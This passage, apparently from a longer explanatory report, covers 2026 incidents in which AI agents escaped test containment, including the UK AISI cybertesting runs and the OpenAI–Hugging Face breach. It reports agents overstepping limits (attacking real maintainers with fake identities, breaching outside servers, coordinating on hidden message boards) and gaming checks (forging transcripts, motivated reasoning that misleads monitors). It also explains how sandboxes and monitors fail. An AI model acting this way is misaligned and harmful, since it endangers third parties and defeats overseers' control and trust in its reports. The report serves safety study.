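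In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases human vigilance had prevented it, where a technical barrier would have been more reliable.

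AISI had deliberately given the agents the internet connection, so they had not escaped from their sandbox. It had accepted the risk with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Mistakes in the task instructions also led agents in some runs to believe that no permitted solution existed. But these mistakes can't explain all the unauthorised actions, because some occurred in runs where the agents had the instructions they needed.

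Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised activity had begun on July 25, and nobody noticed for three days because AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, calling the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start.

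The other five models took no unauthorised action in their 44 runs. By the rule of three, this is compatible with an average rate of nearly 7%. That calculation assumes the runs were independent, but they weren't entirely, because one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

Other tests reached real systems in the same year. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face began during evaluations, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into third parties' systems. In all four, the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

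Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models had done. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other incident as serious. Like any search with a clean result, this one may still have missed something, as the first did.

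AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the July incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was able to resume most of its work by October 1. By then it had tightened control of internet access, introduced monitoring during tests and reviewed its test design. The aim, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), is for test environments to prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

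### Replaying the incident

AISI's researchers also investigated why Mythos 5 had gone so far, and whether it would do so again. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the scenario in a simulation with no internet connection. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The researchers edited a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, then let the model continue from it. Another program supplied realistic responses to the model's actions.

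The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said correctly, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But with 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

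A model's answers about right and wrong are a poor guide to its actions on a long, difficult task. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's behaviour as a form of "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave bad arguments, and all the clearly invalid ones favoured the answer that would let it continue. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers keep such files. Flawed reasoning of this kind can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic had concluded that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in an earlier incident, because the model's reasoning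 justified what it did.

The researchers tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. They gave each model a hacking challenge with a permitted target and counted how often it tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
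| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. It might well attempt an easier attack, and OpenAI's newer, more capable models did attack more often. The score for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring, although zero attacks in 100 independent trials would still be consistent with an attack rate of up to 3%.

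### What if the model knows that it is a test?

In AISI's simulated scenarios, the attack rate fell from 60% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 to 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1 and zero for the later Opus 5.5. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts at the challenge, which may push a model towards forbidden routes, so we can't assume the same rates in ordinary work. But such a large fall could mean that Anthropic has made its models much safer.

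The improvement could also mean that the models have become better at spotting tests. A model that recognises it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, may behave differently. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model follows its developers' intentions, in only 2% of the simulated hacking scenarios. The newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore warned that they couldn't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

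The rule of three shows how much test awareness can weaken the evidence from red-teaming. A model might complete 3,000 trials without a failure but classify 96% of them as likely tests. If it always behaves well when it does so, only the other 120 trials provide evidence of how it behaves otherwise. The upper bound on its failure rate in those other cases is then 3/120, or 2.5%, rather than 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At a million tasks a day, that would allow up to 25,000 failures instead of 1,000. More trials of the same kind would lower the bound slowly, because only one in 25 would add relevant evidence.

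Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. The tests covered long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its performance substantially, and a false description had the opposite effect to a true one. The gap was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective for the test. For instance, an agent might ignore a warning because it thinks the test measures persistence.

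A small experiment on Anthropic's models suggests that the effect varies between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line describing it as part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% of attempts to 7%, but its predecessor Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The line hinted at what the test was for, so the result doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

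Models may also suspect that their surroundings are fake, which can distort results in the other direction. An agent that believes nobody will get hurt may do things it would not do if it thought the harm was real. In AISI's 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the responses to its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate how often it would attack in a real setting. Testers still can't dismiss such behaviour, because in the July incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model has said that the situation isn't real.

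Testers have several partial remedies for these problems. They can make simulations more realistic, but small clues are hard to remove. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that, despite countermeasures, an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a member of staff. Testers can also read the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion, though a model may recognise a test without writing that down. When AISI asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the hacking scenarios had been for, the model identified them as at least partly a test of alignment in 45% of cases. It had raised the idea unprompted in only 2%, but the question itself may have prompted some of the later answers.

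Another approach is to look for awareness of being tested in the model's internal activity. Anthropic did this for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that such awareness had shaped a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how far to adjust their confidence in Anthropic's alignment assessments.

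The most direct way to check a red-teaming test is to compare its results with the model's behaviour in real use, and OpenAI has begun to track the difference. This works for everyday lapses, such as ignoring a warning, which happen often enough to measure. Nobody can check a test for catastrophic behaviour this way, because there would have to be a record of real catastrophes to compare it with.

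## How do AI companies harden the systems their models run on?

Tests can't show that a model will always behave well, so AI companies also limit what it could do if it behaved badly. OpenAI isolates the models it is still developing because it holds that research is not yet advanced enough for it to rely on alignment alone to prevent harm, according to 日本時事新聞.

### What each measure prevents

A sandbox limits the damage that an agent's programs can do. In lighter sandboxes, the programs share the core of an operating system with everything else on the machine, and a flaw in that core can let them escape. A virtual machine adds another barrier by imitating a separate computer with its own operating system. According to The Stack, a technology news site, small virtual machines make escape substantially harder but not impossible.

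Network isolation restricts what the agent's computer can connect to, which keeps the agent from attacking outside systems, sending files out or taking instructions from strangers. The strictest form has no internet connection, so the developer has to supply copies of any software and documents the agent would otherwise download. A looser form allows connections only to approved addresses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes network controls meant to keep working even if an agent compromises one program or supporting service.

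Neither barrier stops an agent from misusing the access that comes with its job. Least privilege reduces that access to what the task needs. An agent that sorts bug reports has to read them, but not change the software or see the payroll. Least privilege also limits the damage when an outsider takes over an agent. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, points out that whoever compromises an agent also compromises every account whose credentials it holds.

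A credential is a password, digital key or other proof of identity. Many credentials work for months or years, so an agent that finds an old one in a file may be able to use it long after its owner has forgotten it. Short-lived credentials, which might expire after an hour, limit how long a stolen one is useful. But software can do a lot in an hour, and expiry achieves little if the agent can renew the credential itself. OpenAI's August statement includes the related step of reducing standing privileges, which are access rights that remain even when nobody needs them.

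Protecting the model weights keeps thieves, and the model itself, from making a copy that would run outside the developer's control. Companies can encrypt the files, restrict who can read them and require a second person's approval to move them. They can also cap how fast data leaves the data centre. If the weights took up one terabyte and the outgoing connection carried at most 10 megabits per second, copying them would take more than nine days, which gives staff time to notice. But companies can't simply keep the weights offline. As OpenAI explained in an older post on secure infrastructure, nearly all of their usefulness to society comes from being online, where they serve customers and researchers use them to develop new models.

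Logs record what an agent did, and alerts flag suspicious activity in them. Logs prevent nothing by themselves, but they help investigators work out what happened and what to repair. OpenAI's August monitoring system starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. The detectors pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

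An alert helps only if the people who receive it have the authority to stop the work, even when another team is waiting for the results. Under OpenAI's August rules, the safety, security and research teams must respond to the most serious alerts by pausing the activity, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On September 20, a configuration error let an OpenAI agent in training send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. US lawmakers were pushing for AI "kill switches" at the time (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

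Automatic stopping removes some of this delay. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the system behind the company's 35-second limit. The system acts on the servers that produce the model's output, so it works even if a researcher forgot to include an off switch in their program. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails. OpenAI loses some work when that happens, but an agent can't keep running by disabling the system.

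### Why shared internal services matter

Isolation is rarely complete, because agents need software, data and somewhere to put their results. Companies often provide these through internal services that many agents share. If one of these services is connected to the internet, an agent with no connection of its own can use the service to get out. Isolation therefore depends on the security of every service the agent can reach.

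Suppose an agent can reach ten services, and each has a 1% chance of containing a flaw that would let the agent out. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one has such a flaw is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Unlike extra layers of defence, extra services increase the risk, because the agent needs only one way out. Removing five of the ten would cut the chance to about 4.9%.

According to Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the agents that broke into Hugging Face first left OpenAI's network through the only service they were allowed to use to reach outside it. The Stack reports, based on OpenAI's disclosures, that the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. A stronger sandbox would have made little difference because the agents were using a connection that the sandbox permitted.

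Shared services can also connect agents that are supposed to work separately. If two agents can write to the same storage, one can leave a message for the other. OpenAI responded to the breach partly by removing shared services that might be vulnerable. The services that remain need the same quick repairs, monitoring and red-teaming as the sandbox.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

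How much access an agent should have depends on its work. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for deciding this. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet understand dangerous capabilities well enough to base rules on them, so they concentrate on three factors outside the model, similar to the features of the environment that Bengio and colleagues identify. These are the deployment context (the system's intended use and setting), the system's affordances (the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world) and its permissions (its authorisations to use them).

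A network link between an agent and a machine is an affordance, and a rule that lets the agent send commands over the link is a permission. Removing the link is more secure than withholding permission to use it, because the agent may find a way round a rule.

If an agent will advise the operator of an electricity grid, the company first looks at the deployment context, where the stakes are high because a grid is critical national infrastructure. The company also has to ask how a failure could spread. For example, switching off one line can overload neighbouring lines, which then disconnect and push their load onto others.

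The company next considers which affordances the agent needs. To forecast demand and suggest adjustments, it needs weather data and readings from the lines, but not a connection to the switches. The company can send it the readings through a one-way data link and show its suggestions on the operator's screen.

Finally, the company permits the agent to read the selected data and write suggestions, but not to alter the readings, install software or issue commands. An operator who accepts a suggestion enters the command on a separate system.

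Under these arrangements, an agent with a harmful goal could not switch off a line even if nobody had noticed the goal, but it could still give bad advice. If one suggestion in 1,000 is dangerous and the operator rejects nine out of ten dangerous suggestions, one suggestion in 10,000 leads to a dangerous command. If years of good advice make the operator less careful, and they reject only half of the dangerous suggestions, the rate rises to 1 in 2,000. If the company lets the agent issue commands directly, the rate is 1 in 1,000.

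The operator's approval also takes time, which may be scarce in an emergency. Stix and colleagues accept that reducing human oversight can bring benefits, and ask companies to weigh these against the risks. They also warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access. The grid company could guard against this by letting only someone who doesn't work with the agent change its permissions.

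Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to move AI systems into higher-stakes work with wider permissions. An assessment made when an agent only gave advice would provide little evidence about its safety after such a change.

### How well do companies protect their model weights?

In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a scale of five security levels for protecting weights. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

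| RAND level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state organisations when the theft is a top priority |

Developers widely accept that they should protect their models' weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that 11 companies address this in their policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

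The protection is still weak against governments. On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies are at or just below level 3, according to two articles relaying the report, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) and *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) puts both below level 3.

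Anthropic disputes this account of the reviews and objects that RAND carried them out without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. The exact level matters less, though, because Anthropic had made a similar admission in August. According to Faisal, the company said in its risk report that sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use previously unknown flaws were "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and that no developer of the most advanced models could yet stop such attackers.

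RAND designed the scale with human thieves in mind. An AI agent that tried to copy its own weights would start inside the company's network, perhaps with valid credentials and expert hacking skills. It would therefore resemble the sophisticated insiders whom Anthropic's safeguards don't cover. A company can watch an agent far more closely than it can watch an employee, but only if its monitoring covers the systems where the agent works.

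### OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements in late 2026

OpenAI's statement of November 18, 2026 divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. Both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. Some safeguards are classifiers, programs that judge whether a request or action is dangerous and can block it. According to 日本時事新聞, the balance of protection changes as the model gains more access.

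| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | The internet and OpenAI's messages, source code and infrastructure | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | The tasks and systems of a wide range of users | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

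During research, OpenAI surrounds the model with a sandbox, a virtual machine and a boundary that cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It says it is strict at this stage because the models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them in very large groups (10,000 agents worked on a single mathematical problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks one by one.

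The move to internal use removes most of the model's isolation, and OpenAI calls it a large change in risk. Before this move, the company tests whether the model evades restrictions and whether monitors can detect its misbehaviour. It also replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model would act. Once employees begin using the model, OpenAI monitors everything it does, especially attempts to send data outside the company. By default, employees who use OpenAI's coding agent must also use a tool that assesses risky actions and refers them back to the user.

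Outside organisations test the most capable models before public release. After release, people and AI agents look for misuse, including patterns that appear only when they compare several accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back some models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The article also notes that OpenAI did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

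These are the company's own descriptions of its safeguards. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from the same month, announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

Anthropic uses many of the same measures. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists weight security, sandboxes for training and testing, reviews of proposed code changes, and sandboxes and blocking classifiers for internal use. It also describes asynchronous monitoring, which examines a model's actions after they happen. This can reveal a pattern of misbehaviour but can't block the first harmful action.

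The report judges that these barriers would be "likely" to mitigate catastrophic harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain contexts. They would be only "somewhat likely" to do so if the misalignment were severe, affected the model everywhere and had gone unnoticed. Anthropic considers this kind of hidden misalignment very unlikely, so its overall case depends heavily on its assessment of the model's goals. OpenAI's arrangements for research depend more on isolation, but those for internal use also rely on alignment.

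Later in August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents involving its models to both a failure of operational security and alignment problems. The company announced changes to its security and alignment work and planned an independent review with METR.

### Is containment the same as control?

Companies responded to the incidents of summer 2026 largely by strengthening their barriers. Verma (2026) objects that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI capabilities, and that "we can't contain or control what we can't see". She makes this argument in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, an article for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit.

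An agent may escape a sandbox through an unknown flaw without raising an alarm, leaving the sandbox looking as secure as before. Detection is also difficult when the agent doesn't need to escape. The Future of Life Institute describes an agent that gradually collects data, credentials and influence through actions that its permissions allow. No single step breaks a rule, so a monitor that checks each action separately may never raise an alert.

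Limited permissions still reduce harm when detection fails. If an agent misuses a credential and nobody notices for three days, it can copy all 50 of a company's databases if the credential opens them all, but only one if the credential opens a single database for one hour.

Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, attributes the attacks on outsiders during UK AISI's July tests to access that was broader than the agents' intended authority. Blocking the agents' access to the public internet would have prevented those attacks even without live monitoring.

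This reply to Verma works best for agents with narrow jobs, such as the grid adviser. An agent that helps build new models may need source code, powerful computers and internet access, and a company can't remove these without making it useless. Safety therefore depends more on detection when an agent has broad permissions. Permissions limit the harm an agent can do with each credential, but an undetected agent can repeat a small harm every day for a year.

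### Cost and delay

These measures slow research. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" in its August statement. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI suspended much of its research involving agents and examined each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused one form of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release next, and kept its largest planned training run on hold.

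OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing as running it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not pay for this monitoring, and that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total computing it monitors.

Such costs tempt companies to protect internal work less than their products. Customers and journalists can see when a product fails but may never learn of an internal failure, and researchers want results quickly. Before the breach, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the research it considered most dangerous and did not cover every training run in which models used tools. ZURB, a design company, quotes Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI as saying that companies won't pay for serious isolation "until they're forced to".

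Internal use may nevertheless carry the greater risk. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic was heavily using an unreleased model, more capable than Mythos 5, to write software and automate engineering. In its risk report, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use, at least for the kinds of misalignment it knows about or expects only in certain contexts.

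Internal use can also reveal problems before they affect the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that misbehaved in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI suspended employees' access, developed new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited use. Keeping the model from employees would have prevented those failures, but OpenAI would not have learned that the model could misbehave in these ways, so early internal use needed strong safeguards.

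Both companies accepted substantial delays in late 2026. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 to investigate the agent that had reached the outside chatbot. On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks for its newest model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) says the delay was to the model's training, but the summary of CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) says it was to the model's release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

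A company that delays alone risks falling behind its competitors. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic called for federal pauses in training. Rules that bound every developer would reduce the advantage of skipping isolation or monitoring, though they would not make either cheaper.

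## What did the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident show about these defences?

OpenAI and a team of outside investigators both published long accounts of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, so readers can check what most of OpenAI's defences were doing during the incident.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent receives a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes without internet access and intended each agent to work alone. It had switched off some of the safeguards its products have because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

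### From a note in May to a breach in July

The first signs appeared during training, two months before the breach. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking for it in an internal service that supplied agents with software. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the service became an unauthorised message board. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access at about that time, but the evaluations and training continued.

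On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alarm the next day. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. It continued until the agents' activity overloaded the service and caused an outage on July 4. OpenAI then took the service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, closed the routes it knew about and switched to a clean copy. It resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7.

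Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, and by that evening they had a new message board. On July 10 one of them found and shared Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the public internet. Between July 11 and 13, agents entered Hugging Face's own systems, ran commands on 41 of its servers, and copied some internal data and four private collections of source code.

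The attack slowed early on July 12, when many of the agents stopped running at the same moment. The outside investigators think an unrelated process probably shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13 and announced the attack on July 16. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face had also gone to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

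By then the agents were working on OpenAI's internal network again. An alarm on July 19 finally led OpenAI to act, and staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. The next day, the two companies compared the credentials they had found and realised they were investigating the same incident.

### Why did the agents attack another company?

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board. Between July 8 and 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation.

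The agents broke into Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how to fool an automated scorer, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct text for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

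Impossible tasks seem to have started much of the trouble. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. An agent that could not succeed honestly kept looking for another way, and the longer OpenAI let it work, the more likely it was to find the board.

Once there, agents divided the work among themselves. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90% joined in, although many had recognised that it was outside their task. A few refused, including one that reasoned that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left.

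The agents' failures were therefore far from independent. If 1 in 100 agents misbehaved independently, a developer running 1,000 agents would face about ten separate problems, each limited to what one agent could do. At OpenAI, an agent that found a way past a barrier could share it with hundreds of others, including agents that might never have looked for one.

### How each defence failed

| Defence | State during the incident | What happened |
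|---|---|---|
| Filters that block hacking | Absent | OpenAI had switched them off for the test |
| Product instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Absent | OpenAI used them in its products, but not in these evaluations |
| Monitoring of the models' reasoning | Absent | It covered many other uses of the models, but not these evaluations |
| Isolation from the internet | Present but defeated | Agents got out through the shared software service |
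| Separation of agents from one another | Present but defeated | Agents exchanged messages through the same service |
| Training to behave as intended | Present but defeated | Most agents on the board joined the attack, and a few refused |
| Reports by staff | Present but not acted on | A team saw the activity in late May |
| Security alarms | Present but not acted on in June | Staff let the run continue after the alarm of June 27 |

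OpenAI had to remove the filters to measure the models' full hacking ability, but it had no similar reason to leave out monitoring, because a monitor that only watches an agent doesn't change its score. OpenAI already monitored many of its most advanced training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents this way.

The isolation was a real barrier, but the earlier clean test had shown only that the testers could not get out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox before the agents found previously unknown flaws in the supporting service.

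In this incident, isolation from the internet and separation between agents depended on the same service, so both defences failed when agents learned to misuse it.

The June 27 alarm worked. It went off two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face, and the responders correctly identified the source of the activity. Stopping the run then would probably have at least delayed the breach, though OpenAI might have restarted the test later with the same weaknesses. The failure was the decision that followed the alarm, and better detection would not have corrected it.

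OpenAI's monitoring never detected the attack on Hugging Face. The July 19 alarm was for the agents' activity inside OpenAI. After the alarm, the agents gained more access before staff began shutting down the runs, and the secrets they read included credentials connected with the security monitoring tool. If the agents had used those credentials to disable the tool, OpenAI could have lost the one defence that was still working.

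### Why the first repair did not last

The repairs of July 5 and 6 dealt with the broken service and the particular route the agents had used to take control of it. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect, because the leaders of the response did not yet know that the board existed or why it mattered. They believed they had fixed a security flaw and could safely restart.

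The agents' behaviour had not changed. The same research model was run again on the same test, which still included impossible tasks, with access to a new copy of the same service. It had also trained during the weeks when the old message board and the unintended internet access were available.

When OpenAI later searched the training records, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one of the runs that produced the model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents had also increased. Training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set one. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and received a reward. If a defender blocks one way around a restriction, an agent with this history is likely to look for another.

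OpenAI went much further in its response after July 19. It blocked ExploitGym from running at all, removed the software service from that research environment, locked away the research model's weights and stopped all training and use of the model. Removing the model alone would not have been enough, because on July 19 agents running on a different research model had found tools and keys left by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator access. Recovering from such an incident therefore includes finding whatever the agents left in place.

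### What the outside investigators could and could not check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment for the assessment and saw about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the models' reasoning. They traced a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between July 7 and 13. The figures for the scale of the incident are therefore fairly reliable.

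The findings about motives are less certain. The records were far too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse them, using GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that the model had lied to them, but could not rule it out. They did catch it making errors and taking the attackers' explanations at face value.

Some of the records were also false. To fool the scorer, the agents developed ways to make a transcript show one action while they performed another. Wijk and colleagues found this in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they noticed were small and obvious experiments, but a more skilful forgery would have been harder to spot. OpenAI's technical report appears to contradict this finding, stating that no observed attempt at such manipulation affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors.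 The two teams may have meant different logs. Wijk and colleagues had not seen the report before publication, so they could not address the difference.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the first signs in May and the later attack on its own network. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether the repairs were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) find these limits more frightening than the details of the attack.

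There is good outside evidence about what the agents did, but little about the defences. Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's alarms, decisions and repairs comes from OpenAI itself.

### Would the missing safeguards have stopped it?

After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer on some records from the incident and found that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. It estimated that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

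These results suggest that the breach was preventable, because OpenAI already had tools that reduce or reveal this behaviour and had not applied them to some of its riskiest work. But the estimates are weaker evidence of how well the same tools would work next time.

The 100-fold figure comes from preliminary experiments and describes how far the rate can fall, which may be further than it usually falls. OpenAI's account gives no starting rate. If the reduction had applied evenly to the 1,200 agents on the message board, about 12 would have remained. Those 12 might never have found each other among tens of thousands of agents, but a single agent started the main board, and others joined because it was there. A rate measured on agents working alone can't show whether a board would still have formed and grown.

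The monitoring estimate benefits from hindsight. During its investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so testing them on that same incident may overstate how well they would detect a new one. A fairer test would use a different incident that the monitors' designers had not studied.

OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, the warning about the message board would have been one of more than 200. And the staff who let the run continue on June 27 had two weeks' notice, far more than the extra day the monitor would have given them.

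The agents had also made the monitor's task easy. They wrote openly about cheating, and Wijk and colleagues saw no case in which an agent tampered with its transcript to deceive people. The result shows that monitoring can catch agents that don't try to hide from it, but not how the same monitor would perform against agents that do.

### The repairs

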